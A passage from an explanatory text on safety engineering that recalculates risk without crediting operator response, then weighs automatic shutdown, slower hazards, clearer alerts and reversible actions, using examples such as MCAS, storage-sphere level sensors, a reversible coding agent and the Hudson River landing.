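### Recalculating the risk with no credit for the person

Before paying for trials, a company can find out how much depends on them by recalculating the risk as if nobody responds. The table keeps the figures from the earlier fuel tank calculation, 0.1 initiating events and a target of 0.0001 overflows a year:

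| Automatic trip fails | Overflows per year if operators fail 1 time in 10 | Overflows per year with no credit | Highest operator failure rate that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 1 time in 500 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 100% |

The last column shows how strong the evidence about the operators must be. If the trip fails one time in 500, operators only have to succeed half the time, which a modest set of drills could show. With the weakest trip, they have to succeed 99 times in 100, which the drills above could not show.

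The check also works without probabilities. An aircraft manufacturer can rate a failure as if the crew did nothing. Repeated MCAS activation would then probably have been rated "catastrophic", which would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. A carmaker can give the malfunction the worst controllability class, C3. The provider of the recruitment software can report all 400 wrongful rejections, counted before recruiters review them.

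No response isn't always the worst case, because people sometimes respond in ways that make things worse. An operator can shut the wrong valve, and some of the physicians who consulted an AI assistant changed right answers to wrong ones. A worst-case analysis has to include harmful responses as well.

To be fair to the operators, the company should also remove each automatic layer from the calculation, one at a time. An automatic trip that nobody has tested for five years may deserve less credit than the operators' response.

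### Alternatives to relying on a response

If the no-credit result is too high and the evidence for the response is weak, the company can change the system. Each option has costs:

| Change | What it improves | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | Acts without waiting for a person | Equipment, testing and lost production | False shutdowns, and sensor faults that block real ones |
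| Slower hazard | Gives people more time | Lower output or more space | Nobody notices, however long it takes |
| Clearer alert | Makes the problem easier to recognise | Design work and trials | The alert is wrong or arrives among many others |
| Reversible action | Allows correction after a mistake | Delay or storage | Nobody looks for the mistake |

Automatic shutdown is the usual choice when people are too slow, but it has to balance missing real hazards against shutting down by mistake. In Bridges's example of storage spheres, the inlet valve closes only when two level sensors both read high. Suppose each sensor misses a high level one time in 100 and gives a false high reading once in ten years, independently of the other. If both have to agree, false shutdowns almost disappear, but the pair misses about 2 high levels in 100. If either can close the valve, the pair misses only 1 in 10,000,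 but shuts the plant down by mistake about once in five years.

A shutdown can also create a hazard elsewhere. A valve that closes quickly against the flow from a long pipeline sends back a pressure surge that can burst the pipe. MCAS is another case in which added automation introduced a new hazard.

Slowing the hazard often works because it gives people more time to respond. If the 20-metre tank fills at 2 centimetres a minute instead of 4, they have 14 minutes instead of seven. But filling the tank from empty then takes nearly 17 hours instead of a little over eight, and a ship may have to wait at the jetty.

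Clearer alerts can help a lot when a problem is hard to recognise. In a French simulator study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, air traffic control told pilots to speed up and descend, and the automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast. Nine of the 16 pilots did not work out what was happening. When the display showed that the pilot's input conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly. But the designers of that display knew which conflict to look for, and designers can't write an alert that explains a fault they didn't foresee.

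Making actions reversible suits software particularly well. A coding agent can move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, so a developer who approved the command without reading it has a month to notice and restore them. This doesn't help once an email has gone out or a valve has released its contents.

### What automation can't replace

People sometimes save a system in ways that no designer planned. Joslin gives two examples from aviation. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of an Airbus soon after take-off from New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River. In 1989, an airliner lost all its hydraulic systems, and the crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying engine thrust. More than half the people on board survived. Joslin argues that neither crew had an explicit procedure for its emergency, and that an AI system could not have learned one from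 events that hadn't happened yet.

Successes like these are famous partly because they are unusual, so they can't support a number in a safety calculation. But they show what a company might lose if it removes the operator's role along with the credit for it. The company can often credit the automatic shutdown instead and still leave operators the controls, information and practice to deal with what the shutdown doesn't cover.

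Someone who can override a faulty shutdown can also override a working one. An operator who has seen three false shutdowns this year may assume the fourth is also false and reopen the valve. The site could let operators stop the flow at any time but require a second person, using a separate level reading, to confirm that it is safe to restart. The crew over the Hudson had no time for such a check, but a fuel delivery can usually wait.
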